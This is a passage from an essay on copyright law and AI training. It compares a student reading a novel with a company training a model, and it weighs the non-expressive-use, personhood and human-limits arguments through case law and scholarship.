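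Japan's legislature added a similar rule, Article 30-4, to the Copyright Act in 2018, and it came into force in 2019. According to *The Flexible Copyright Exception for 'Non-Enjoyment' Purposes*, the article allows any use of a work that aims neither to enjoy the work nor to cause another person to enjoy it, including commercial data mining. In the translation Sobel quotes, this means enjoying "the thoughts or emotion expressed in the work". The wording follows the Act's definition of a work, which Japanese Law Translation's version of the *Copyright Act* (1970) gives as a creatively produced expression of "thoughts or sentiments". The article also mentions computer processing in which no human perceives the expression. It does not cover uses that would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests.

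WIPR's *Is Japan Still A Machine Learning Paradise* gives the example of a painting that a developer feeds into a machine-learning algorithm as colour values. This is "often" a use without enjoyment, since nobody is looking at the painting. The case is harder when the developer wants the finished model to produce paintings that people will enjoy. Sobel reads the article as excluding systems that learn the appealing qualities of works in order to compete with them. A developer could answer that its customers will enjoy new paintings and never see the old ones. The words Sobel quotes don't clearly settle the dispute, because they leave open whether enjoying a style that a model learned from a painting counts as enjoying what the painting expressed.

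### Models that learn to write

Sobel had raised this problem for American law in 2017, several years before the lawsuits over chatbots. He accepted the copying of photographs to train facial recognition, because developers use them to learn the geometry of people's faces, which no photographer created. He worried about programs like Smart Reply, a Google feature that suggested answers to emails. Google first trained it on 238 million messages. In 2016 six Google employees described training a program on a large collection of ebooks to make the suggestions more conversational. They wanted the program to learn how novelists phrase things, which is much closer to what copyright protects. Sobel concluded that a developer who trains on expression to produce expression can't rely on the reasoning of the Google Books case. He left open whether such training could be fair use on other grounds.

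Charlesworth makes the objection more broadly. She says that in all the cases AI companies cite, the defendant copied for a function such as search or compatibility, whereas generative AI companies copy books for their prose and pictures for their look. She also disputes the claim that a model only keeps information about its training works. A table that gave the first word of *Pride and Prejudice* as "It", the second as "is" and so on to the end would be information about the novel, but it would also reproduce the whole text. She is right that "information" can include the work itself, but this doesn't show that a model contains such a table for every book. A model may retain one passage almost word for word and only traces of another.

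The defenders answer that the public never receives the authors' protected expression. Sag gives the example of a coffee cup drawn by the image generator Stable Diffusion. The cup is round, white and one-handled, and doesn't closely resemble any particular cup in the training data. OpenAI told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that a model trained on many pictures labelled "cup" learns "cup-ness". Bracha adds that the value of training comes from patterns common to many works. On this view, a model trained on thousands of thrillers gives its users the conventions of the thriller, which Bartz doesn't own.

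Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on LAION, a public collection of captioned images. When Brauneis searched the collection for "cup", he found an impressionist painting of a cup of tea, a "Coffee Dragon" and a surrealist sketch of a castle in a teacup. LAION's captions name thousands of artists, many of them alive and working. A developer who wanted a model to learn only what a cup looks like could have left all of this out. Developers keep it because their customers ask for pictures in particular styles, and he argues that the model has to learn artists' individual choices to produce such pictures.

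The defenders have a better case when they argue from what finally reaches the public, but an old dispute over player pianos shows how much depends on that output. In 1908 the US Supreme Court held that the pianos' perforated rolls were not copies of the music, since even an expert musician could not read them. Congress reversed the result the next year because, as Grimmelmann says, the pianos played for human ears. Nobody can read a model's weights either, and they too produce something for people. But a piano roll plays the same tune every time, while a model mostly writes text that no author wrote. A model that reproduces a novel is like a piano roll, and Sag's own condition would exclude it. The dispute is over the other cases, in which people enjoy new writing that is good partly because the model was trained on good writing.

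### Three meanings of "expression"

Charlesworth says that developers exploit expression, and Sag disagrees. Each is partly right, which Brauneis explains by separating three meanings of "expression."

Constitutive expression consists of the individual creative choices in a work, excluding facts, theories and functional parts. For example, the fox who narrates George Saunders's story *Fox 8* writes "Chikens". That spelling is a creative choice by Saunders, although nobody could own it in isolation.

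Actionable expression is a combination of such choices complex enough for copyright to protect, so copying it into another work infringes. In *Nichols v. Universal* (1930), filmmakers had borrowed a good deal from the play *Abie's Irish Rose*, including a secret romance between a Jewish and an Irish Catholic lover and a quarrel between their fathers. Learned Hand held that they had not taken enough to infringe.

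Felt expression is the aesthetic reaction, or the pleasure or displeasure, of someone who experiences the work.

The student and the model both use the expression that makes up a work. The student studies how Andrea Bartz chose to end her chapters, and according to the order in *Bartz*, Anthropic valued well-written books for their writing. If a non-expressive use is one that doesn't depend on an author's choices, training a generative model doesn't qualify.

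Sag has written that training is non-expressive as long as the outputs aren't substantially similar to any work in the training data. Brauneis replies that this is a tautology if "expression" means actionable expression, the kind that could support an infringement claim. Neither a student nor a model normally puts actionable expression into new work. A student's photocopying of a novel she will never imitate closely is therefore non-expressive in the same sense, but the law gives her no general exemption for it. Sag's claim doesn't explain why a company should get an exemption that the student lacks.

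The only difference between the two cases is that the student can't help having an aesthetic reaction to the expression in *The Lost Night*, while a computer, as far as anyone knows, has none. So the non-expressive use view has to rest on the machine's lack of experience if it is to exempt the company without exempting everybody.

### Should a lack of feeling count?

Brauneis thinks it should not, because copyright was never only about pleasure. The US Constitution gives Congress power over copyright "to promote the progress of science and useful arts", and the first federal act, in 1790, was another act for the encouragement of learning. Most of the works Americans registered in the early years were practical. A bookkeeping manual gives its readers little pleasure, but its author still has a claim against anyone who copies it to learn bookkeeping.

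He also denies that people write novels or paint pictures purely to entertain. OpenAI had suggested this when it told the US Patent and Trademark Office that training was a completely different use. People learn perspective from paintings as well as from textbooks. Authors publish knowing that readers will learn from their work, so a company that trains a model on a novel is using it for one of the things novels are for.

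To show what the felt version would allow, Brauneis imagines an employer who gives its staff drugs that block all pleasure, then has them read copied books and write essays on request. If copying is free whenever nobody enjoys the result, this employer could copy every book for its staff without paying. That absurd result is a good argument against a rule about pleasure alone, but a weaker one against Sag. In an earlier article that Brauneis quotes, Sag counted a use as non-expressive only if the copier did not intend to enable human "enjoyment, appreciation, or comprehension" of the expression. The drugged staff would still understand what they read, so under Sag's definition the employer would have to pay.

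Adding comprehension to the rule deals with this example but makes the rule harder to apply to machines. Few people think a language model enjoys a novel, but many more would say it understands one in some sense, since it can summarize the plot and explain the jokes. Sag's definition excludes this kind of understanding only because it includes the word "human".

### What Grimmelmann disliked about the rule

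Grimmelmann thought the courts had decided these cases correctly, but he worried about the rule that resulted. Under it, a scholar who runs a million books through a computer pays nothing, while one who reads a few books closely pays full price for them. The rule charges for personal engagement with books, even though judges based it on respect for that engagement.

"Full price" is too strong, because the second scholar can borrow her books from a library. But she may not scan the library's copies and keep the scans, as Google was allowed to do. The difference also grows with scale. A service that relays one radio station to listeners by telephone infringes, while the 2014 ruling on TVEyes excused the copying of more than a thousand stations. The 2018 decision removed that oddity, but anyone whose project is a borderline case still has a reason to replace human readers with software.

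Grimmelmann was also uneasy about who benefits. Spammers' programs chop up Shakespeare and sports reports to make text that will fool spam filters, which are also programs. A law that allows all copying for machines would allow this too. More tentatively, he asked who had decided to let AI researchers use everything people have written, when this plainly helps them build more capable machines but does little to make those machines respect human goals. Copyright may be a poor tool for either problem, as he half concedes. Still, a rule based only on whether a person reads the copy can't distinguish useful machines from harmful ones.

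### Two defences that pull apart

The technology industry has used both defences. In the same Patent and Trademark Office inquiry, the Consumer Technology Association argued that AI reads as people do, and OpenAI argued that AI does something people don't do with books. Brauneis remarks that moving from one argument to the other can feel like a reversal of polarities. Both views would let the company train on *The Lost Night*, the process view because its model is like the student and the non-expressive use view because the model is unlike her.

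A lawyer can argue in the alternative that AI training resembles human learning and that it is a non-expressive use. The US Copyright Office rejected both arguments, as The Decoder reported in *US Copyright Office says fair use does not cover AI trained on...*. Rejecting both is consistent, because a machine can learn quite differently from a person and still exploit what authors created.

Someone might combine the defences by saying that a model learns the same kinds of things as the student but lacks her experience of reading. On this account, learning is free for everyone, and authors charge for the experience. This is coherent, but the model's lack of experience is then the only reason the company may copy and the student may not.

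If researchers found good evidence that a model experiences something when it processes a novel, the process view would be a little stronger. It never required experience, but its critics could no longer object that the machine feels nothing. The non-expressive use view, in its felt version, would fail for that model, because the copy would now have a reader. The reader would do nothing wrong, since copyright doesn't restrict reading. But the developer would be like someone who photocopies a novel for a friend, and would need another excuse for the copying.

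Sag could keep his rule by pointing out that it refers to human readers, and the Japanese article also refers to perception by human beings. His answer would then depend on whether the one experiencing the work is human (substrate) rather than on whether anyone experiences it (function). He would have to explain why only human experience counts.

A court that preferred the function-based version would have a different difficulty, because it would have to decide whether a machine has a personal reaction to a book. Outsiders can observe and question a machine, but Grimmelmann argues that no test will ever show whether it has such a reaction. If he is right, neither side could prove the point, which is partly why he suggests asking instead whether a machine responds to legal penalties.

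## The view that the freedom belongs to persons

On the personhood view, the student is free to read *The Lost Night* because she is a person, and reading is part of how people form opinions, develop and take part in public life. She plainly responds to the novel, though nobody may ever prove whether a machine does. Supporters don't need to show that a model learns differently from her. They would say that even if it learned in the same way, it has no opinions to form and no life for a book to improve, so the reasons for her freedom don't apply to it.

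### What the freedom does for readers

Litman finds this reason in copyright law. She imagines authors who write new works and then lock them in bank vaults. They might enjoy writing, but nobody else would benefit, so a copyright law that produced this result would be pointless. She concludes that one purpose of copyright is to get people to read. Other scholars defend readers because some of them will become authors, but Litman thinks this misses most of what matters. Two readers of the same novel picture its characters as very different people, and she values that use of the imagination even if neither reader ever writes anything.

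Litman also wants the law to guarantee readers' freedom, because copyright owners who merely tolerate a use can change their minds. A computer copies each screenful of an ebook in order to display it. If owners controlled every copy, a publisher could in theory grant or refuse permission each time a reader looked at a page, which Litman finds indefensible in a law meant to encourage reading. She therefore doesn't object to copying by machines as such, but the machine in her example copies the book so that a person can read it.

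The US Supreme Court gave private reading constitutional protection in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969). It overturned Robert Stanley's conviction for possessing obscene films, which police had found while searching his home for evidence of illegal bookmaking. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that a state has "no business telling a man, sitting alone in his own house," what he may read or watch. Stanley didn't have to show that the films benefited anyone. But his freedom was a privilege in Hohfeld's sense, and in 1971 the Court held that it gave nobody a right to sell him such films.

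*A Right to Read Anonymously* (Cohen, 1996) described a threat to private reading from publishers. Companies were developing software that could tell the copyright owner every time a customer opened an essay, and charge separately for browsing, printing or copying an extract. The owner could combine these records with other data to build a profile of the customer's tastes. Cohen argued that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, should also protect a right to read anonymously. Freedom of speech is worth little to people with nothing to say, and what people say depends on what they have read and heard, so they need to be able to form their opinions without anyone watching.

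Cohen limited this right to works that somebody was willing to supply, and it would restrain a private publisher only if the government was somehow involved. It also wouldn't make books free. She pointed out that a publisher could collect an anonymous payment for each use. So freedom of thought is a strong argument against letting owners supervise readers, but a weaker one against letting them charge.

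These arguments have little force when applied to training. If a court had published a list of everything the student had read, Cohen would have considered it a serious intrusion. The court in *Bartz* published a detailed account of which books Anthropic had collected and what it did with them. This may have embarrassed the company, but it didn't expose anybody's private thoughts.

This doesn't show that Anthropic needed permission. A good reason to let people read isn't a reason to stop anyone else from doing something similar. To show that Anthropic needed permission, a supporter of the personhood view also needs the premise that copying requires permission unless the copier has a good enough reason to go without it. US law is close to this, because Congress gave copyright owners the right to make copies and left everyone else to rely on exceptions such as fair use. If the personhood view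 is right, Anthropic can't defend itself by saying that its model is like the student, though it can still offer other defenses.

### What authors hope for from an audience

Brauneis also argues from the author's side. AI companies often stress that they train on "publicly available" material, which suggests that its authors were happy for anyone to experience it. He asks why people make their work public. Some want to persuade others of a political opinion. Musicians hope that people who like one song will pay for more or come to a concert. Sellers post pictures of their products to find buyers, and website owners earn money from advertisements. Others want to be liked, or just want their families to know what they are doing.

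All of these people need an audience that can be moved by a work, remember how it felt and act on the memory. Brauneis says a training program can do none of this. It extracts an author's creative choices without giving the author any prospect of a sale, an admirer or a convert. Someone who hoped to influence the opinions a model expresses would have little chance, since most developers say any one work has an infinitesimal effect.

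This is consistent with his view that a machine's lack of aesthetic reaction doesn't excuse the copying. He thinks the lack of feeling makes training unlike reading, but he doesn't think an activity is free just because it is unlike reading.

Many human readers disappoint authors too. The student might borrow Bartz's novel from the library, forget who wrote it and never buy a book by her. Brauneis accepts that not everyone reacts as an author hopes, and relies on human audiences' ability to react that way.

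Two court decisions cause him more trouble, because they let people use public works while avoiding the conditions that made it worthwhile to publish them. In *Fox v. Dish* (2014), a federal appeals court in California allowed customers to record television programmes and skip the advertisements automatically, even though the advertisements paid for the programmes. In *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007), the same court had ruled that a website doesn't display a photograph in the legal sense if it shows the picture by directing the visitor's browser to the server where the original is stored. A photographer who earns her living from advertising can therefore lose visitors to a rival page that shows her pictures.

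Brauneis replies that in both cases people still see the work. They may admire it and look for more by the same person, and a company that removed the credits would break a separate rule. The distinction is fair, but it means lost income alone doesn't make a use unlike reading. The author's remaining complaint is that the audience can't come to know and value her work.

AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with some independence, complicate the argument further. Some now keep notes between sessions and can place orders for their users. Suppose a man asks his agent to find a thriller for a holiday. The agent processes a sample chapter of *The Lost Night*, records that the pacing suits him and buys the book. The next summer it checks its notes and orders Bartz's latest novel. She has gained a repeat customer, whether or not the agent felt anything when it processed her chapter.

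At least for a bookseller's purposes, then, memory and the ability to act can exist without emotion. If people may read freely because readers sometimes become buyers, this agent has a fairly good claim to be part of the audience. But only the man on holiday can be moved by Bartz's work, if that is what authors mainly want from readers.

Unlike the agent, the program that adjusts the weights in a training run doesn't record that the book was good, and it can't order the next one or recommend it to a friend. The finished model might recommend Bartz months later to a customer who asks for a thriller. The student would also buy the next book some time after reading the first, so the delay doesn't matter. The important difference is that the student connects the text with its author and remembers it as a book by Bartz. A model may associate her name with her novels, but it may have learned this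 from reviews, and it may use what it gained from her prose without mentioning her. Developers could strengthen the connection, for instance by building models that send customers to the authors they draw on. Brauneis's argument is therefore a good objection to the way companies train models now, but it doesn't show that a machine could never be part of an author's audience.

### The same premise with the opposite result

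Abraham Drassinower, a legal theorist, also puts persons at the centre of copyright. In a review for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, the law professor Jessica Silbey explains his theory that a work is an author's communication to an audience, not a thing. The audience may respond by criticizing the work, parodying it or using its ideas. Drassinower therefore treats readers' freedom as part of authorship, while most lawyers see it as an exception that limits what authors own.

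If copyright is about people addressing one another, many copies fall outside it. Someone who uses a copy only as a technical tool, or keeps one for personal use, is not addressing anyone. Silbey concludes that these two points, if taken seriously, would make the copying for language models lawful. That would hold even for a company that downloaded millions of books without permission, and even if readers came to prefer the model's books to the originals.

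Brauneis and Silbey can agree that the machine is not a reader. Brauneis infers that the developer can't claim a reader's freedom, while Silbey infers that copyright doesn't apply to what the developer did. They differ because Brauneis assumes that the owner controls every copy the law doesn't excuse, while Silbey assumes that the owner controls only copies that bring the work to an audience. The developer needs an excuse only under Brauneis's assumption. Congress gave owners the right to reproduce a work in copies and didn't mention an audience, so in the United States Silbey's conclusion would have to rest on fair use or a new statute.

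Drassinower's theory would also let the student download a pirated copy of *The Lost Night* to read at home, because she addresses nobody by downloading it. In this respect the theory is fairer than an exemption for machines alone. Whoever put the copy online would presumably still infringe, since that person offered the book to the public. But Bartz could lose a sale whenever a reader found the pirated copy.

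### Whether a machine can be an author

In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, Judge Millett (2025) held for a three-judge panel of the federal appeals court in Washington that the Copyright Act requires a human author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler had applied to register the copyright in *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture made by his program, the Creativity Machine. He named the machine as the only author and himself as the owner, and the Copyright Office refused. Ryan Abbott, the law professor behind the principle of legal neutrality, argued Thaler's appeal and lost. US courts haven't decided whether a machine can be a reader.

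The Act doesn't define "author", so she looked at what Congress assumed about authors elsewhere in the Act. An author owns the copyright as soon as the work exists, and so must be able to own property. The copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. When an author dies, a surviving spouse, children or grandchildren inherit the power to end certain old transfers of the rights. Congress also referred to authors' nationalities, homes and intentions, and required a signature from anyone who transfers a copyright. Where Congress mentioned machines, it treated them as tools that have owners.

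Millett didn't treat any one of these as essential. Many authors have no children, and nineteenth-century American law recognized married women as authors even though it barred them from owning their copyrights. She relied on the pattern as a whole, and on what people thought about computers when Congress passed the Act in 1976. Two years later, a commission Congress had set up to study the question reported that a computer was an "inert instrument", like a camera or a typewriter. That is a poor description of an agent that shops for novels, but Millett had to work out what Congress had meant by "author".

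Thaler had pointed out that companies can already be authors. Millett answered that Congress says only that an employer is "considered" the author of what its staff create. A human has to create the work first, and the law then passes the rights to the employer.

The full D.C. Circuit refused to rehear Thaler's case in May 2025, and its order, *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), notes that none of its judges had asked for a vote. On March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to take the case, without comment, according to Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. Such a refusal leaves the ruling in place but doesn't mean that the justices agree with it. Schneider (2026), in *The Final Word?*, says it ends Thaler's efforts, "at least for now". Wolters Kluwer's legal commentary *Thaler v. Perlmutter* predicts that the ruling will have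 little practical effect, because applicants can name the person who made or used the AI as the author.

Supporters of the personhood view might hope to extend the reasoning about authors to readers, but that is hard to do. Thaler was asking for exclusive rights, and a legislature that creates rights has to decide who can hold them. Students are free to read because Congress left reading out of the owner's rights, so it never had to say who counts as a reader. The Act mentions authors' widows and grandchildren but has nothing comparable about readers, so a court using Millett's method would have very little to work with.

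The U.S. Court of Appeals (2025) left open whether machines could ever qualify as authors. It didn't decide whether the Constitution requires a human author. It observed that people might one day build creative machines that respond to economic incentives, such as Data, the android in *Star Trek*, and left that problem to Congress.

### Three meanings of "person"

Someone who says that the freedom to read belongs to persons may mean that it belongs to human beings. The copyright lawyer David Nimmer opened *Brains and Other Paraphernalia of the Digital Age* (1996) with a mock licence that allowed people who bought the journal to read it "provided that they are human beings". This biological test is easy to apply, and Millett used it for authors. But Litman, Cohen and Brauneis value reading for what readers do with it, such as imagining characters, forming opinions and remembering what moved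 them, and none of them shows that only beings with human bodies could do these things.

Their reasons better fit a second, function-based meaning, in which a person is any being with certain capacities. Theories of moral status address which capacities make a being's interests count.

In law, a person is anything that can hold rights and duties, including a company, and legislatures and courts decide what qualifies. Grimmelmann (2016), in *There's No Such Thing as a Computer-Authored Work*, can imagine machines that respond to incentives, can't simply be told what to do and have something like a personality. He thinks that if courts ever accept such machines as authors, it will be because other areas of law already treat them as persons, so copyright would be late to change. The law can take a long time to recognize capacities that already exist, as it did with married women.

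| Meaning of "person" | Anthropic | A present-day model | A machine that thinks and feels as people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human being | No | No | No |
| Being with the relevant capacities | No, though its staff have them | Disputed | Yes |
| Legal person | Yes | No | Only if the law says so |

Anthropic is a person only in the legal sense, which has the least to do with why people need to read.

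### The developer's freedom

The law puts duties on Anthropic, not Claude, so the privilege in dispute is the developer's. That Claude isn't a person therefore doesn't settle what Anthropic may use Claude to do with books.

As Millett mentions, Congress amended the Copyright Act in 1980 so that copying a computer program is not infringement when the copy is an essential step in using the program with a machine. The permission belongs to the person who owns the copy of the program. So Congress can excuse copying because a machine needs it, without treating the machine as a reader, but it hasn't written such a rule for training.

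Anthropic, as a company, can't read a book. The law often treats employees' acts as the company's own, as it did in the *Texaco* case, but there the scientists had copied the articles for their own use. Nobody at Anthropic read seven million books, so the company can't claim to have been exercising its employees' freedom to read.

The company has a better argument if it relies on people outside it. European campaigners for text and data mining used the slogan "the right to read is the right to mine", meaning that anyone with lawful access to a text should be free to analyse it by computer. They start, as Litman and Cohen do, from a person's freedom to read, and add that she may use tools. A literary scholar who runs a thousand novels through a program to study their chapter endings is a person trying to learn. If the freedom exists for the sake of people's thinking, it would be odd to withdraw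 it because she uses a computer.

Brauneis's objection to perceptual parity applies here too, since treating the computer's copies as reading removes limits that other learners face. The campaigners' slogan at least still requires lawful access, which Anthropic's pirated downloads wouldn't meet. But it would allow whole books to be copied, so anyone who accepts it has to believe that the scholar's gain in knowledge justifies this copying.

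This justification is weaker for training than for the scholar's research. She learns from her program how chapter endings have changed, but Anthropic's engineers learn nothing about how Bartz ends a chapter by training a model. They get a product to sell, and some of their customers will learn from it. A customer who asks how thriller writers build suspense may get a useful answer, while one who asks for a finished chapter may learn nothing.

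A company also can't assume that its customers' freedom covers its own copying. In *Princeton University Press v. Michigan Document Services* (1996), a federal appeals court ruled against a shop that copied excerpts from books and sold them in packs to students. Although the students needed the excerpts for their courses, the shop was copying for profit and had to justify its own conduct. Anthropic's position is better insofar as its customers receive new text instead of Bartz's, but it too has to justify its own conduct.

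The law sometimes protects a company's freedom for other people's benefit. In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that stopped companies from spending money to influence many referendums. The Court thought that the public had an interest in hearing what a bank had to say, even though a bank doesn't have political opinions in the way a voter does. Copyright also has a public purpose. In *Thaler*, the US Court of Appeals repeated the old principle that the public's benefit comes before the owner's reward. If models help people learn and create, that is a reason to let companies train them, even though neither the company nor the model is a person in the sense that Litman and Cohen care about.

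This is the best reply to anyone who says that only persons should be free to learn from books, but a freedom based on public benefit is less secure than the student's. She may read *The Lost Night* even if she learns nothing and goes on to write bad novels, just as Stanley could keep his films without showing that they were good for anyone. A company that relies on public benefit has to show that the public does benefit. If a legislature found that training did more harm than good, it could require licences for training without restricting readers.

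## The view that the freedom was set with human limits in mind

The student doesn't have to show that her reading benefits the public. On the limits view, lawmakers could give her this freedom because every learner they knew of was slow and forgetful, and so could do authors little harm. That reason doesn't cover a company that trains a model on millions of books, because the company doesn't share those limits.

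Someone can accept this argument without settling whether a model is a person or whether training is really learning. But the argument doesn't by itself show that Anthropic did anything wrong, because when the reason for a freedom doesn't apply to a new case, people still have to decide what the rule for that case should be.

### Performances and copies

The idea that people may learn freely because they are slow and forgetful does not appear in any statute, but Brauneis finds indirect evidence for it in how Congress arranged the exclusive rights. Reproduction and distribution concern lasting copies, while performance and display concern passing experiences of a work, such as a concert. Congress regulated performance and display much more lightly. It did not restrict private performances, so a family can watch a film at home without infringing. For public performances and displays, it listed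 eleven exceptions and created special schemes for cable television, jukeboxes and satellite broadcasts.

He attributes this to how little people retain from a performance. Someone who hears a song once usually can't reconstruct it or work out how to imitate its style. To do either, she needs a copy that she can pause and replay.

To illustrate this assumption, Brauneis imagines people with near-perfect memory for sights and sounds, who could reread at will any page they had seen and recall any painting in full colour. He doubts that such people would have written our copyright law. Showing a friend a page would have the same effect as giving her a copy, so they might see no reason to exempt private showings or to treat performance and reproduction as separate rights.

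Music streaming gives him a real example. An online station that chooses the songs itself can rely on a licence that Congress wrote into the statute, but a service that lets listeners pick their own songs has to negotiate with the owners of the recordings. A federal appeals court explained in 2009 that a listener with enough control over what she heard would not need to buy the music. This is better evidence than the thought experiment, because Congress made the rule stricter once a performance became nearly as useful as a copy.

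Human limits probably don't explain the whole pattern, and Brauneis says only that they account for it in "substantial part". Litman and Cohen would say that the law exempts private performances because nobody should supervise what people read and watch at home, which would still be a reason for the exemption even if people had perfect memories.

The thought experiment is also more relevant to showing works than to remembering them. In the imagined world, copyright owners might well control who could show a page to whom, but it doesn't follow that someone who had seen the page would need permission to remember it.

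### Seventy-six thousand years of reading

Brauneis asks whether a computer does more with a work than a person could do after merely seeing or hearing it. If it does, excusing the computer's copies favours people who use computers over people who don't, rather than putting people and machines on equal terms.

His main example is the amount of text. He cites an estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4, a model it released in 2023, in about three months on 13 trillion tokens, or roughly 10 trillion words. For a person who reads 250 words a minute, the sum is:

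10,000,000,000,000 words ÷ 250 words a minute = 40,000,000,000 minutes

That is about 76,000 years without a break. At eight hours a day, it would take her about 228,000 years.

The corpus figure is much less certain than the arithmetic, because it comes from a Twitter post about an old model. Reading time grows in proportion to the corpus, so three times as much text would take three times as long to read. But the argument doesn't need an accurate figure, because the reading would still take 760 years if the post had overstated the corpus a hundredfold.

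Brauneis acknowledges that many people could divide the work among themselves. But the training program analyses every text in exactly the same way, and a group of readers could match that only if their reading overlapped and they checked that they had read the same thing. They would need lasting copies to do this, which people generally have to pay for or justify. Brauneis also suspects that models memorize more text word for word than people do. He concludes that a developer can't describe its computers as "merely reading".

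Exceeding human limits isn't enough to make copying unlawful, though. No one could read all the books that Google scanned, but the appeals court still held that the scanning was fair use. Brauneis points out that the court did so without deciding that Google's computers were just reading. His argument therefore rules out only the defence that a machine is just reading, and developers can still try others.

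### The Copyright Office's answer

The US Copyright Office used the same argument when it rejected the comparison with human learning in its report on AI training, released as a "pre-publication" version on May 9, 2025. According to HHR Art Law's *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Version of Third Report on Generative AI* (2025), the Office still had not issued a final version that July, after the Trump administration had fired the Librarian of Congress. Courts may find the report persuasive but don't have to follow it.

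The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3* rejects the comparison between human and machine learning for two reasons. The first, which repeats a point by Brauneis, is that human learners have no general exemption for copying. The second is that people keep only "imperfect impressions" of works, filtered through their own personalities, histories, memories and worldviews, while training involves perfect copies and almost instant analysis, and produces a model that can create at "superhuman speed and scale". The Office then quotes Brauneis's claim that training "transcends the human limitations" underlying the exclusive rights. In the introduction to his published article, Brauneis says more cautiously that it "likely" does.

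Part of the Office's argument compares the imperfect impressions in a reader's head with the perfect copies in a developer's files. A fair comparison would be between the reader's memory and what the model's weights retain. The argument also treats forgetfulness as one consideration with having a personality and a history. Forgetfulness is a limit that engineers could build into a machine, but it wouldn't give a model a personality or a history, which are closer to what the personhood view values.

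The U.S. Copyright Office thought that training a general-purpose model on a large and varied collection will often be transformative, though how transformative depends on how the developer uses the model. Training a model on books and articles so that it can moderate online posts gives those works a very different purpose, while training one on a cartoon series to produce pictures of its characters hardly changes the purpose. The Office did not conclude that training is generally unlawful, so someone can reject the comparison with human learning and still find much of it fair.

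Ed Newton-Rex, a former executive of Stability AI, defends the limits view by appealing to what authors expected. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, quotes him in *Comparing AI Training to Human Learning Is Cartoonishly Absurd* as saying that every author wrote knowing that other people would learn from the work. "That was priced in," he says. In his view, authors did not expect machines that could learn from their work and then produce competing work at scale.

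Newton-Rex is probably right about most books published before 2020, but authors' expectations change. An author who publishes a novel today knows that companies train models on novels. If actual expectations settled the matter, developers might need permission for old books but not for new ones, which can't be what he wants. His argument has to rest on what authors were entitled to expect. American judges have struggled with the same problem in privacy law.

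### How watching a car became a search

People often have privacy because spying on them takes a lot of work. *Structural Rights in Privacy* (Surden, 2007) calls this protection a latent structural constraint. Such a constraint is a by-product of whatever is difficult or expensive with the technology of the day, unlike a fence, which someone builds on purpose.

Surden gives the example of court files, many of which contain Social Security numbers and details of people's finances. When courts kept these files only on paper, anyone who wanted the information had to visit the records office, ask a clerk for them and search through possibly thousands of pages. The public was allowed to do this, but hardly anyone did. Searchable websites removed the protection this effort had provided, although no legislature had decided that the information should be easy to find. Surden compares the change to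 an unnoticed repeal of a privacy law.

Surden expected the same pattern in intellectual property. If he is right, a gap in the law isn't always deliberate. Congress left reading out of the exclusive rights, but it had no reason to consider a reader who could get through ten trillion words, so the omission is weak evidence of what Congress would have wanted for such a reader. Surden doesn't claim that lawmakers must always restore a protection that technology has removed. He says it is a policy question whether the difficulty of searching paper files protected something worth protecting.

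The U.S. Supreme Court has faced this question in cases about tracking. In 1983 it let police use a radio beeper to help them follow a car on public roads, where anyone could have seen the car. In *US v. Jones* (2012), officers had attached a GPS device to a Jeep and recorded its movements for four weeks. The majority ruled against the government because the officers had physically intruded on the Jeep.

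Justice Samuel Alito, joined by three other justices, agreed with the result but thought the physical contact was trivial. He was concerned that tracking had become cheap. Before computers, he wrote, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following a car for four weeks would have taken a large team of agents, several vehicles and perhaps aircraft, so the police would have done it only in an unusually important investigation. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and he concluded that brief monitoring on public streets was still not a search but that four weeks of it was, at least in the investigation of an ordinary offence.

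A majority of the Court adopted this reasoning in *Carpenter v. United States*. It held that police need a warrant to get the location records that a phone creates when it connects to cell towers (McCubbin, 2018, *Summary*). Timothy Carpenter's records covered seven days and let police see where he had already been, which no team of agents could have done.

These decisions are a good model for the limits view. An officer may still follow a car in person without a warrant, but needs one to obtain a similar record from a machine that can track everybody at almost no cost. The justices preserved the old freedom for people without having to decide whether a GPS device really "watches" anyone.

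The comparison is weaker on what the limits protected. The justices were defending people's privacy from the government, an interest the Constitution already recognized. Copyright has never protected authors from well-read competitors. If a model harms Bartz only by helping other people write good thrillers, a developer could say she has lost an advantage she was lucky to have. Bruni, in *Training on Trial*, recalls Justice Stephen Breyer's remark during a copyright hearing that, for all he knew, the monks "had a fit" about Gutenberg's press. The monks had benefited from the slowness of copying by hand, but few people now think printers owed them anything. Supporters of the limits view need to show that authors deserved the protection that readers' slowness gave them, perhaps because the income it preserved gave them a reason to write.

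Copyright law offers a closer example. Anyone may resell a used CD, but in 2018 a federal appeals court refused to let customers of the company ReDigi resell songs they had bought from iTunes. Bruni explains that a second-hand book wears out and circulates slowly, whereas a digital file stays perfect and competes directly with new copies. She thinks human learning is "perishable" in a similar way and a model's is not. The court worried about competition from perfect copies, but its main reason was that sending a file over the internet makes a new copy. So the case gives more support to the argument that developers make copies than to the argument that they learn too much.

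### Readers who never forget

If the student is free to learn because she forgets, it is hard to explain why people with exceptional memories have the same freedom. A member of Brauneis's imagined population, living among us, could borrow *The Lost Night* from a library, read it once and reread it in her head for the rest of her life. She would infringe if she typed it out, but nobody would think she owed Bartz more than other borrowers do. Judge Alsup took this for granted in his remark about a person who memorizes the modern classics.

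The Copyright Alliance quotes the novelist David Baldacci, who read everything by John Irving and says that, unlike AI, he can't remember every line. But even if he could, he surely wouldn't owe Irving anything extra.

Supporters of the limits view can reply that lawmakers write rules for typical cases. In an example from Surden, a speed limit of 65 miles an hour also forbids some safe driving at 67, because a rule that judged each driver separately would be too hard to administer. Similarly, a legislature that leaves readers alone because nearly all of them forget what they read does not need to identify the few who remember. Doing so would require testing people's memories, a worse intrusion than the monitoring by publishers that Cohen objected to. Readers with exceptional memories also write no faster than other people, and nobody can duplicate them as a developer can duplicate a model.

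This explains why the law makes no exception for the woman with the perfect memory, but not quite why charging her would seem so wrong. Even if a cheap and harmless test could identify people like her, most of us would still object to a fee for remembering, which suggests that her freedom depends partly on her being a person.

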